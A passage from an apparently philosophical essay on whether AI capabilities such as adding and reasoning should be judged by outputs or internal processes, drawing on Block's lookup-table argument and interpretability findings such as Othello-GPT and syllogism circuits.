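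A critic could object that the machine would break down after an hour, just as the table of sums fails with three digits. Block replies that the programmers could prepare a list for any fixed length, and that no human could keep up a conversation for 500 years either. The critic might answer that people *could* go on indefinitely if they had unlimited memory and never died or got bored. Block accepts this, but points out that this answer separates a person's memory from the mechanisms that process language. The critic is then describing what goes on inside people, which the theory was supposed to avoid. Anyone who says that a procedure could add longer numbers if it had more memory is also describing internal workings.

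*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows its lack of intelligence. To succeed, such a reply must identify something in the conversation that would reveal this lack. One candidate is the machine's ignorance of this morning's news, which cannot be on a list made last year. But Block notes that a castaway who has heard no news for 25 years can still be intelligent.

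Block doesn't say what kind of processing intelligence requires, beyond a "richness" that the machine lacks. His argument rules out one way of producing sensible replies and leaves others open. "Intelligent" would then be more like "climbed", which fits neither the water pattern nor the mousetrap pattern. People can climb a mountain by many routes and with all sorts of equipment, but someone who reaches the summit by helicopter hasn't climbed it.

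This way of thinking is less persuasive for addition. Children memorize a table of the 100 sums of single digits and use it whenever they add longer numbers. Nobody denies that a child who remembers that 8 + 7 is 15 can add 8 and 7. The program with 10,000 answers stores more sums than the child and does less with them, but it is hard to say at what point remembering a sum stops being a way of adding.

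### Evidence from inside a network

If a capability word refers to a process, testers can include that process in their definition of success. Harding and Sharadin point out that conditions for success usually apply to a model's outputs but could also apply to its internal states. A tester might require the model to represent a certain property of the input or perform a certain kind of computation. Such a requirement could distinguish capabilities that their behavioural test cannot. For example, a model that understood words might behave exactly like one that was only sensitive to which words tend to occur together.

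In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) look for evidence of understanding inside networks. They start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts or aspects are connected. Their opponents think that language models are real-world approximations of Block's machine, or at best collections of shallow statistical tricks.

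Othello-GPT is a network trained to continue lists of moves in the board game Othello, without being given the board or the rules. A single move can flip many discs, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square. Researchers could nevertheless read the state of all 64 squares from the network's activations. When they changed the activations to represent a flipped disc, the network chose moves that were legal on the altered board, even if they were illegal on the real one. So the network must have been using its record of the board to choose moves. Towards the end of a game, however, it seemed to rely on this record less, perhaps because simpler rules were good enough.

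Beckmann and Queloz's other main example is Nanda and colleagues' network for modular addition, which went from memorising sums to calculating them. The training penalised large weights, which favoured a compact method over thousands of stored answers. At several points in training, the researchers tested memory and the calculating circuit separately, by disabling the circuit and then by disabling everything else. They found that the circuit formed first, and that accuracy on new sums rose sharply only as the memorised answers disappeared. Beckmann and Queloz describe this as a change from rote memorisation to "principled understanding".

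Their conclusion doesn't depend on whether the network uses the clock or the pizza algorithm, since both calculate sums that were not in the training data. But the example is weaker evidence that testers need to look inside the network. Testing it on new sums would have revealed the same change, because the early network got most of them wrong. Internal evidence matters more for large language models, whose training data may contain almost any question a tester thinks of.

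### Success in unfamiliar ways

Defining a capability by a particular process risks denying it to systems that succeed in some other way. Philosophers raised this objection against the theory that each type of mental state is a type of brain state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory seems to imply that creatures with different brains could not share our beliefs or sensations, however similar their behaviour and internal organisation were to ours. Critics called this chauvinism, by analogy with prejudice in favour of one's own group.

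Block agrees that chauvinism is a mistake. Suppose humans draw conclusions by applying rules directly to English sentences, while Martians first translate the sentences into a language that makes their logical form explicit. It would be absurd to conclude that the Martians are not intelligent. Block's view avoids this conclusion because it excludes only certain kinds of processing.

But even a short list of excluded processes can be controversial. Block also denies that a computer would be intelligent if it calculated the movements of every particle in a person's body and used the results to reply as that person would. This claim is much less obvious than his verdict on stored conversations, because nobody would have written the replies in advance and the calculation would go through a stage corresponding to each stage of the person's own thinking.

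Language models provide real cases of unfamiliar methods. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59 using several mechanisms in parallel. One places the sum at roughly 92, another determines that it ends in 5, and a third that it ends in 95. Together they favour 95, the right answer. A tester who required column-by-column carrying would have to say that the model cannot add, which would seem odd to someone who only wanted a correct total.

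Beckmann and Queloz call such combinations a "motley mix" of mechanisms, ranging from memorised fragments to general procedures. They argue that we need concepts of understanding less closely tied to the human case. They also think the mixture gives us less reason to trust a model, because a shallow shortcut can outweigh a good procedure. Humans use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think humans are better at overriding them. The mixture is a reason to find out how a model succeeds before relying on it in new situations, but not by itself a reason to deny that the model can do what it reliably does.

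For harmful capabilities, often only the result matters, as with a lethal virus. Harding and Sharadin's examples include writing effective phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. An email that a model pieced together from memorised fragments could do as much damage as one it composed afresh.

### "Adds" and "reasons"

Mathematicians define addition by its results. Every pair of numbers has one sum, and any method that always produces it is a method of addition. In everyday speech, "add" can also describe an activity, since a diner who copies the total from a friend's notes hasn't added up the bill. But people say that a calculator can add even if they don't know or care how it works.

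"Reason" is arguably more like "climb". A student who copies out a correct proof has reached the right conclusion without reasoning. A detective who reasons carefully from false testimony may accuse the wrong person. So a correct conclusion seems neither sufficient nor necessary for reasoning. Reasoning depends on whether the premises led the person to the conclusion in a suitable way.

Someone might instead treat "reasoning" like "water", as a name for whatever process people use when they draw conclusions. Block considers this reading of "intelligence". If it were correct, and human brains turned out to search through stored conversations, Block would admit that a machine that conversed in the same way was intelligent. Psychologists might find that people draw conclusions by several unrelated processes, in which case "reasoning" would be more like "jade", which names two different minerals.

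These readings can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Beckmann and Queloz discuss research on how language models judge syllogisms, short arguments such as "All apples are edible fruits, all edible fruits are fruits, so all apples are fruits". The researchers found a circuit that correctly processes an argument's logical form. But other mechanisms respond to what the argument is about and can override that circuit, so the models are less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises.

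Suppose two models judge whether 100 syllogisms are valid. In 80 of them, the argument is valid and the conclusion believable, or the argument is invalid and the conclusion unbelievable. Model P calls a syllogism valid whenever its conclusion is believable, so it gets those 80 right and the other 20 wrong. Model V has a circuit that checks logical form, but a second mechanism overrides it whenever the conclusion's believability suggests a different answer, so V gives the same 100 answers as P. If researchers disabled the mechanisms that respond to believability in both models, V would get all 100 right, while P would do no better than chance.

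If "reasons" describes results, P and V reason equally well on this test. If it describes process, P does not reason about these arguments, but part of V does. Whether V as a whole reasons would then depend on how often its answers must come from that part.
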